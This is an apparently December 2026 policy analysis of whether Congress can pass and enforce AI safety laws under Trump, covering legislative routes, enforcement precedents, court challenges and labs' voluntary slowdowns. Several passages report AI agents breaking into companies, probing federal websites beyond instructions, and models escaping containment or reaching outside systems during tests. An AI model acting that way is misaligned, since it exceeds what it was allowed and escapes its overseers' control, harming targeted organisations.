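That headline is evidence that the must-pass route is weak. If lawmakers from both parties will not include chip controls without Trump's approval, even during a scandal about Chinese intelligence, they are unlikely to force a testing law on him. Passage of the chip controls would be weaker evidence that Congress could pass a testing law, because Republicans have wanted to keep advanced chips from China for years, and many who vote for that would oppose a federal regulator for American labs. The administration may have eased the pressure on itself by issuing its own rule in November on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips.

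Trump might accept export controls on chips if Congress insisted. In 2019 he hesitated over a bill supporting protesters in Hong Kong because he was negotiating a trade deal with Xi, but he signed it after the House passed it 417 to 1. Chip controls would affect American labs indirectly, by slowing Chinese rivals and so weakening the argument that the United States can't risk slowing down. They would not restrain OpenAI or Anthropic themselves, which might even gain from having less competition for chips.

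Democrats will get only one good chance to use the annual defense bill before the election. Recent defense bills have become law in December, so the one written in 2027 should pass in time, but the next will probably come after the presidential vote. Spending bills offer more chances, because most federal funding runs out on 30 September each year. They are best suited to funding an agency or barring it from spending money on something. Congress could use one to fund government testers, or to require CAISI to publish what it learns. It could also attach a whole AI law to a spending bill if leaders agreed, as they have with other subjects when they needed to pass everything at once.

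### Forecasts since the election

Analysts disagree about how likely AI legislation is under Trump. Reuters, in a report AsiaOne carried on 7 November, said it faced "steep odds", but also quoted Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he said, without giving a figure. Mills thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could try to put AI rules into must-pass bills. Shakeel Hashim was more confident, predicting a strong law in the first months of 2027.

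Investors seemed to take the possibility seriously. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, according to Smith. But AsiaOne also attributed the fall to fears that the companies' huge spending on AI would not pay off, so the fall can't be used to estimate the probability of legislation. Congress could also hurt technology companies' profits without restricting AI models, by limiting data centers or raising their electricity costs.

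Mills's point about a crisis is reasonable, but recent events suggest the crisis would have to be severe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, and the labs disclosed more incidents in September. Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that month that the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic AI event happened before the election, and otherwise act between the election and January. Neither the disclosures nor the election had led to a safety law by early December. To change enough votes, a future incident would probably need identifiable victims and damage that Republicans could not blame on a single careless company.

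### What each route could carry

Judging by the precedents, measures have a better chance of becoming law if they are narrow, already familiar to the administration, or tied to China. The table applies these precedents to the main AI proposals. Its column on veto-proof majorities covers both overrides and cases where Trump signs because an override is likely, since both need about the same number of votes.

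| Measure | Signature as part of a deal | A veto-proof majority | A defense or spending bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Possible if he can grant exceptions | Possible | The best route |
| Emergency power to shut down a model | Possible, since his officials would hold it | Possible after a serious incident | Possible |
| Required testing and incident reports | Possible in return for limits on state laws | Unlikely | Possible if leaders of both parties agree |
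| A license before every major release | Unlikely unless it copies his own reviews | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| A ban on fully automated AI research | Only with a change of mind or a deal with China | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The Sanders–Casar ban and pause | No realistic prospect | No realistic prospect | No realistic prospect |

Of the available measures, required testing best combines usefulness with a chance of becoming law. Hawley supports it, the accord contains a voluntary version, and Trump's administration already examines models before release. Democrats would probably have to give up some state rules to get it, and the resulting law would be closer to what was discussed in the Thune–Klobuchar talks, with a stronger regulator, than to the SAFE AI Act. An emergency shutdown power might be easier to pass by itself, because officials might never use it and senators can describe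 it in one sentence.

The ban bill would fail by every route. Some Democratic senators would oppose it, so it would start with fewer than 56 votes and need more than four Republicans just to reach a final vote. Speaker Mike Johnson has said a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, and Trump promised in September not to hinder the industry. Negotiators on a defense bill would not risk the military's budget by adding a measure that divides both parties.

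Casar's narrower ban on recursive self-improvement has a slightly better chance, because it could leave existing products unaffected and Trump has now told Xi that he favors some guardrails. If the two leaders agreed that neither country would let AI design its successors without human approval, Republicans could vote for a law to enforce the agreement without opposing their president. Trump has given no sign of seeking such a deal.

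## Whether a law would be enforced, and in time

If Trump signed an AI law, or Congress passed one over his veto, his officials would still decide how strictly to enforce it until he left office in January 2029. For most of 2025, he declined to enforce a law against TikTok that both parties had passed by wide margins. Even a willing administration would need time to hire testers and write standards, and AI could change a lot in the meantime.

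### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress told ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The law took 50 days from introduction to signature, because party leaders attached it to military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The vote was 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell. After that, a company that kept TikTok in its app store or hosted its data would owe $5,000 for each American user. With 170 million users, the penalty could reach $850 billion.

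Congress set huge penalties in the TikTok ban so that the law would not depend much on the government's willingness to enforce it, according to the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) in *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*. This worked only briefly. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Two days later, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai cut off its servers. TikTok was down for about 12 hours before Oracle and Akamai restored service, apparently because Trump's team had informally promised to protect them.

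Trump took office the next day and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He also ordered her to tell the companies in writing that they had not broken the law, and to defend the executive branch's exclusive right to enforce it, according to the legal site Lawfare. The law let a president extend the deadline once, by 90 days, but only if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump did not certify this and kept issuing new orders instead.

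Apple and Google were more cautious than Oracle. They kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters*, and restored it only after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. In April Bondi sent further letters to at least ten companies, whose names 9to5Mac published. In one, she told Apple that it "has committed no violation of the Act", according to Techdirt's *Don’t Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed*. Lawfare found that in some letters the Justice Department said it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the companies. ByteDance handed the American business to a new joint venture in January 2026, a year late, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

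*Trump’s Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban*, in the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, called the refusal "blatantly unlawful". A later article there, *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban*, found hardly any serious legal defense of it. But nobody was in a position to stop Trump. Only the attorney general could sue for the penalties, and the Supreme Court has long held that people generally cannot make the government prosecute someone else. It applied that rule in 2023 against Texas and Louisiana, which wanted more immigration arrests. Congress could have objected, but Rozenshtein saw no willingness to do so after influencers and campaign donors backed TikTok.

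### Would an AI law fail in the same way?

An AI law would be easier to neglect than the TikTok law. Anyone with a phone could see that TikTok was still available, and Trump had to issue public orders to keep it there. If the Commerce Department accepted a weak test of a model that a lab used privately, few people outside the lab would know. The December bills also depend on officials to set standards, license verifiers and send evaluators into companies, so an administration could defeat much of such a law by doing this work slowly.

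The election date would give labs more reason to comply, however. In January 2025 the companies that dealt with TikTok faced four years of Trump. A lab that broke a law in June 2028 would have less than eight months before the next president took office. That president could still penalize the lab, since the government usually has five years to seek civil penalties. Reason pointed out that the TikTok law has the same limit. Bondi's letters may not protect the companies from later penalties. Lawfare called their reliance on her promises "a remarkably risky bet", and Akamai warned investors that it might still be liable.

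So a cautious lab might obey a law that Trump had promised to ignore, as Apple and Google did for 25 days. How long it kept obeying would depend on the penalty. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a penalty of $10 million a day, so a violation lasting from 1 June 2028 until the inauguration would cost $2.33 billion. That would deter most companies, but perhaps not one that believed it was a few months from superintelligence.

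A lab that broke the law at the president's invitation would also risk penalties if he changed his mind. Rozenshtein noted that Trump could reverse his decision not to enforce the TikTok ban at any moment, which gave him power over Apple and Google in unrelated matters. Labs already have reasons to keep Trump happy, and an unenforced law with heavy fines would add another.

### Writing a law for an unwilling administration

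Congress can make a law depend less on the president, most simply by putting exact duties and dates in the statute. For example, "Publish the results of these tests 30 days before release, starting on 1 January 2028" needs no regulation, while a duty to "meet the standards that CAISI sets" has no effect until CAISI sets some.

Congress can also give the industry a reason to want rules written quickly. In 1984 it banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. That made the industry want the rules finished, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would work similarly, because it would last until the new department had its rules in place. But a default restriction strict enough to worry the labs would also alarm the four Republican senators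 whom Democrats need. If Congress writes exact duties into the law instead, the tests it lists in 2027 may be obsolete by 2028.

Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the law in federal court. They have had this power for children's online privacy since 1998, and the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have given them a version of it for AI. Many states would use it. But the privacy law bars a state from suing a company while a federal case against that company is pending. If an AI law copied that rule, the Justice Department could protect a lab from state suits by filing a weak case first. States would also need to find out about violations, so state enforcement works best when labs also have a duty to publish or report.

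Private lawsuits would let people enforce a law without waiting for officials to act. The SAFE AI Act would allow them by making developers liable to third parties whom their models harm. But federal courts only hear suits from people who have suffered a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a claim by 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals. It allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other companies. A business hacked by an AI agent could therefore sue a lab, but a citizen who was merely worried could not sue a lab for skipping a safety test.

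Lab employees could fill part of that gap. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep a share of the money recovered. A similar provision would give engineers a reason to report a hidden violation. But the government can usually have such a case dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023.

Protected funding is the weakest of these remedies. Congress could fund a testing office with fees on the labs, so that its funding couldn't be cut in the annual budget. Congress tried something similar with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered the bureau's staff to stop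 work.

These methods suit duties that a judge can check from a document, such as whether a lab filed a report on time. They do little for a license or a stop order, because the commerce secretary has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, and a state attorney general cannot make that decision instead.

### Who would do the testing

All three December bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the department would have to build on CAISI. Trahan gives the office's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In March 2024 Congress provided no more than $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The British government had committed £100 million to its own equivalent the year before.

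According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a rule that labs must pass a test before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI can test only two models at a time and five labs want approval, either some labs wait or the tests become a formality, and an administration that dislikes delay would choose the second.

Enforcement need not take many people or much money. Suppose the SAFE AI Act put 20 evaluators in each of five labs, at $300,000 a year per person for pay, benefits and equipment. That comes to $30 million a year, three times the 2024 sum but a tiny share of the federal budget. Computing power would cost extra. Hiring takes longer than appropriating the money, since federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job and many evaluators would need security clearances. An administration that wanted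 to enforce the law could still have a team in place within a year, but one that didn't could freeze hiring, as Trump did across most of the government on his first day back in office.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would avoid some of this by relying on outside evaluators. Those organizations would need staff too, and under a licensing system the government would have to approve them before they could begin evaluating labs. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That seems right if the administration wants the law to work. If Congress expects the administration to delay enforcement, outside evaluators are the better choice, provided that the law names or approves the first of them.

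### Challenges in court

The labs could also ask judges to strike the law down. Their best free speech claim would be against a requirement to get a license before releasing a model, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that require official permission to publish. In a 2000 case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A lab would argue that a model is code and that it produces speech.

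The government would answer that it was regulating what a product can do, such as break into computers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The TikTok decision also helps the government. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but upheld it because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China and was not trying to suppress any opinion. The government could make a similar defense of a license that depended on hacking or weapons tests, but a license that depended on whether a chatbot gave misleading political answers would be very hard to defend.

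Disclosure requirements are less likely to be blocked in court, especially if they cover plain facts. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A company can report that a model escaped from its test environment without taking a position on anything that contentious.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would face a different challenge. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic importance. The bill expressly lets CAISI set these limits, which helps its case, but it doesn't say how strict they may be. A lab would argue that Congress had given an agency power over a whole industry without telling it how to use that power.

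Fines may also take longer to collect than a reader of the bills would expect. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own proceedings, because defendants are entitled to a jury trial. If judges applied that reasoning to an AI regulator, the regulator would have to sue a lab and win before collecting a fine.

A judge can suspend a law while a case goes on, so a lab could eventually lose its case and still be unregulated through the election. Congress can shorten the litigation by sending all challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as it did with the TikTok law. The Supreme Court gave its final ruling on that law less than nine months after it was signed. At that speed, an AI law signed on 1 April 2027 would get a final ruling by late December. The Justice Department might refuse to defend the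 law, as it did in 2011 with a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. House leaders hired their own lawyers to defend that law, and a Democratic House could do the same.

### When a law would take effect

If Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 April 2027, less than three months after the new Congress convened, its emergency powers would be available almost immediately. Most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after signing, a delay Hashim and colleagues called "a very, very long wait". That would be 1 October 2028, five weeks before the election.

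Those provisions would be in force by election day only if the bill were signed by 7 May 2027. If Democrats attached it to the annual defense bill and Trump signed that in mid-December 2027, its main rules would take effect in June 2029, under the next president.

Congress has seldom moved that fast on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, presents the FRONTIER Act's move from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks as surprisingly fast. More than four months after its introduction, the bill was still not law. The TikTok law went from introduction to enactment in about seven weeks, but leaders of both parties wanted it and could attach it to a military aid package.

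Congress could set a delay shorter than 18 months. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, because it mostly requires companies to publish and report things they already know. Congress could start those duties early and allow more time for duties that require evaluators and standards. With a six-month delay, even a law signed in December 2027 would apply from June 2028.

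Emergency stop orders could keep a model out of use through the election. If the commerce secretary issued a 45-day provisional order under the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2028, and a 90-day final order when it expired, the model would stay out of use until 13 November, six days after the election.

But the emergency power in the July bill could be used only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act's power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A lab that gradually turned its research over to AI without an accident might never meet that test. The secretary would also have to be willing to use the power. The export directive against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that Trump's officials might be willing, but they backed down within three weeks.

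### How much could change in 18 months

Whether the delay matters depends on how fast AI improves, especially how soon it can do AI research without much human help. Researchers disagree about this partly because they measure different things.

METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. That length had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would double four and a half times between April 2027 and October 2028. If a model could do a week's work when Trump signed the bill, its successor could do more than five months' work by the time the rules took effect.

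Those tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so a lab could automate nearly all its programming and still need its scientists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities that matter most for research are becoming harder to measure, which makes a regulator's job harder.

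In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the piece of text that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

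*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

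The steeper line alone is not enough to tell what caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a rival explanation in *gw's Shortform*, noting that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the work and the results arrived all at once. If so, the fall in loss should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas a speed-up driven by AI should continue.

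There are also doubts about loss as a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The later stage of training accounts for much of that gap. Broad indexes of ability also show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to a METR research note of 5 December, summarized by the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is real, but it does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

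This also matters for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, because CAISI would have to choose a measure before it could set a limit. Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that labs would put more effort into the later stage of training, which loss does not capture.

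The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up research is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

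The skeptic nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offered a more ordinary explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found this earlier speed-up in three of its four measures. Anthropic's doubling may simply reflect its later use of the same technique. If nostalgebraist is right, that doubling happened once and will not cause further speed-ups.

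Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the same way in October, when the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported. The October report measured the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about its causes, so both could be true if AI's help is offsetting research that gets harder each year. The measured result deserves more weight than an executive's remark, though it describes only past progress.

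In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI meets that target, it will have one six months before the main rules of a law signed on 1 April 2027 would take effect. Companies often miss such targets, and a model that Thomas Kwa described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026 put 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. But that forecast predates most of the evidence above.

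Paul Christiano, who helped invent the practice of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. That risk depends on how well people can control AI as well as on how quickly it improves. Two of the three years fall before the election. His warning does not establish when a takeover might happen, but somebody who takes it seriously could not regard October 2028 as a reasonable starting date for a law.

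The 18-month delay is a problem even if AI has not already set off a self-sustaining acceleration, and the skeptics make the stronger case that it has not. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about a year, so even at a steady pace the labs would train several more models before the rules took effect.

### What could bind a lab before the election

The table is based on a hypothetical law that combines the main proposals and is signed on 1 April 2027. Provisions that need new standards have the same delay as in the SAFE AI Act.

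| Provision | Possible start | Who has to act | Force on a lab before 7 November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop order | April 2027 | The commerce secretary | Strong, if the secretary uses it |
| Incident reports and published test results | July 2027, with a three-month delay | The lab; states can sue if the law lets them | Dependable but modest |
| Liability to victims | April 2027, for later harm | The victim | Some deterrence, but probably no final judgment |
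| Testing before internal use | 1 October 2028 | CAISI | Five weeks at most |
| License before release | When officials can process applications | The new regulator | Uncertain, and easy to turn into a formality |
| Limits on growth or automated research | After 1 October 2028, once CAISI sets them | CAISI | Almost certainly none |

The provisions that could start soon need either nothing from the administration or a single decision by one official. Those aimed most directly at automated research would start last, because they require evaluators, standards and an agreed measure of progress.

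Congress could make the rule on testing before internal use take effect sooner. With a six-month delay, it would apply from 1 October 2027, more than a year before the election and five months before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. CAISI would have to hire its first evaluators within those six months and begin with whatever tests existed. The law could require labs to wait if CAISI were not ready, so the labs would want it properly staffed. If the law instead let labs go ahead, the administration could make the rule ineffective by hiring no evaluators.

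## Whether the labs change course because a law is threatened

If the threat of a law is enough on its own to make labs more careful, weak enforcement and an 18-month delay before the law starts matter much less. In the autumn of 2026, several labs promised to slow down, and two of them delayed or paused training. But most of this happened before Democrats won Congress, when the labs also had other reasons to be cautious.

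### The pledges of 12 September

In June, five months before the midterms, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company also proposed fines tied to a lab's global revenue and wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

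In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a test. On 12 September Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the whole industry to slow down.

He gave two reasons, and neither was legislation. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

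Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Lau and colleagues noted that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no such commitment. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it took nine hours for all four labs to support a slower pace.

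Altman's promise was clearly a response to a rival's. Amodei's staff probably influenced his. The title of his essay echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, and the essay linked to the letter. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This account flatters his own strategy, but labs do compete hard for a small number of researchers, and Anthropic had just lost Coxon.

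Congress may also deserve some credit. On 10 September, people close to the talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar said the senators' safety bill might appear within a week. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban nine days before Amodei's essay. A lab that wanted to look responsible before senators published a bill had good reason to act that weekend.

### OpenAI's pause

The threat from Congress then faded. By 16 September there was essentially no chance of a law before the midterms, and on 19 September Trump promised not to hinder the industry. OpenAI still paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, which suggests that the threat of legislation was not driving its decision.

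OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's report linked the pause to a separate escape during training on 20 September. OpenAI had also halted some training in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack. Incidents at the company explain the timing of both halts much better than any bill does.

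Congress may still have added to the pressure on OpenAI to respond to those incidents. House Democrats had sent the company 23 questions in August, and if it expected more, it had a reason to stop and investigate. But OpenAI would also have worried about its customers and the federal agencies whose websites its agents had probed.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The next day AI executives signed the White House accord, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests to keep releases on schedule. If OpenAI knew the article was coming, it had another reason to hold the model back.

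OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so OpenAI itself would decide when the pause ended. By November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore left customers without a better model for at most about two months.

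### What Anthropic asked for before and after the midterms

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence that politics can influence a lab, because the company's position changed between October and November. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would have strictly limited when the government could act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says officials could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would have let labs pay their own evaluators and would have overridden some state laws.

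*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices that wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill. The draft left out some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay because staff were still working out whether they could be written as policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a draft bill to be what its author is asking for.

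On 30 November, 27 days after the midterms, Amodei outlined a much stronger law. It would require risk assessments, testing by the government or government-licensed organizations, and evaluators inside the labs. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes his proposal to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety had improved to match. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

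The election may have encouraged Anthropic to ask for more, since offering a weak draft makes little sense when Congress is about to write a stronger one. But the backlash came before the election, and Cimino said in October that work on the pacing ideas was under way. Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

At the same time, Anthropic on its own postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

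The company also adopted the waiting period, but set it at 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every 120 days. It could use each new model in its research for 106 days before the next one arrives if the wait were 14 days, but for only 30 days if the wait were 90. It could keep using the older model throughout. A lab that accepted the longer wait alone would fall behind its rivals, so voluntary limits are likely to remain much weaker than those the same lab would accept as law.

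| Date in 2026 | Step | What had just happened | Prospects for a federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman matches his promise on evaluators | Coxon's resignation and another Anthropic incident | A Senate bill was reportedly about a week away |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training | A model's escape, and agents' misconduct on federal websites | Senate talks had stalled |
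| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The pause, three days earlier | Still stalled |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training and adopts a 14-day wait | The midterms, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up | Democrats were about to take over Congress |

Congress could have influenced the labs in September, before the Democratic victory, because labs can read election polls. Anthropic's November steps are the only ones in the table that followed the victory. Amodei presented them as showing that he believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, so they were partly an argument for a law. Anthropic was trying to influence Congress at least as much as it was responding to pressure from it.

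### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term refers to companies shaping regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic.

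The suspicion extends beyond the right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (September 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but argued that the industry should not police itself.

A slowdown could help Anthropic if it froze every lab in its current position. It could also hurt the company, because the leader would usually be the first to reach a limit on capabilities, and rivals could catch up while it waited. The details of the law would determine which effect was larger. Rules for frontier models are also less of a barrier to small competitors than most regulation is. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have put its heaviest duties on about five companies, though those duties might still discourage a startup from growing large enough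 to face them.

Sacks's charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. The October draft would have been convenient for Anthropic because it let labs pay their evaluators and kept the government from acting until disaster was imminent. The November plan would be inconvenient, since it includes mandatory government tests and a wait of up to 90 days. Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation leads people to accuse the company of regulatory capture, and he was already asking for binding rules before the leak.

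Sacks's position matters more than his motive. If he persuades Trump that a testing law is a favor to Anthropic, Trump will have an easy way to explain a veto.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Within a week of the September pledges, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Lau and colleagues, the plaintiffs claim that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If so, customers would be paying for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition.

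The labs' best defense is that they made no agreement. American law lets competitors copy one another, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone cannot support an antitrust suit. The plaintiffs can point to Altman's public promise to match Amodei's. But Altman promised to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow a product, and Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific.

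An actual agreement among labs to slow down would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineering society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a justification. Labs that agreed to train fewer models would be making a similar argument.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute labs for coordinating, but it cannot stop customers from suing them. Congress can prevent those suits by passing an antitrust exemption. In 1990 it gave the television industry a three-year exemption so that networks could agree on standards for violence.

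A similar exemption might be the only thing Congress could give the labs that would directly help them slow down together. It would need no new agency, and Trump prefers to let the industry police itself. But he told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so he might refuse to sign a law meant to slow the labs down.

### When companies regulate themselves to head off a law

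Threatened laws have changed other industries. In December 1993 senators held hearings on violent video games, and two months later they introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry set up its own rating system. The industry launched one in September 1994, and Congress dropped the bill. At the time, Democrats held both chambers and the White House, so game companies had good reason to believe the threat.

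*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the threat of a law can lead companies to regulate themselves. In the model, campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that a law is no longer worth the effort.

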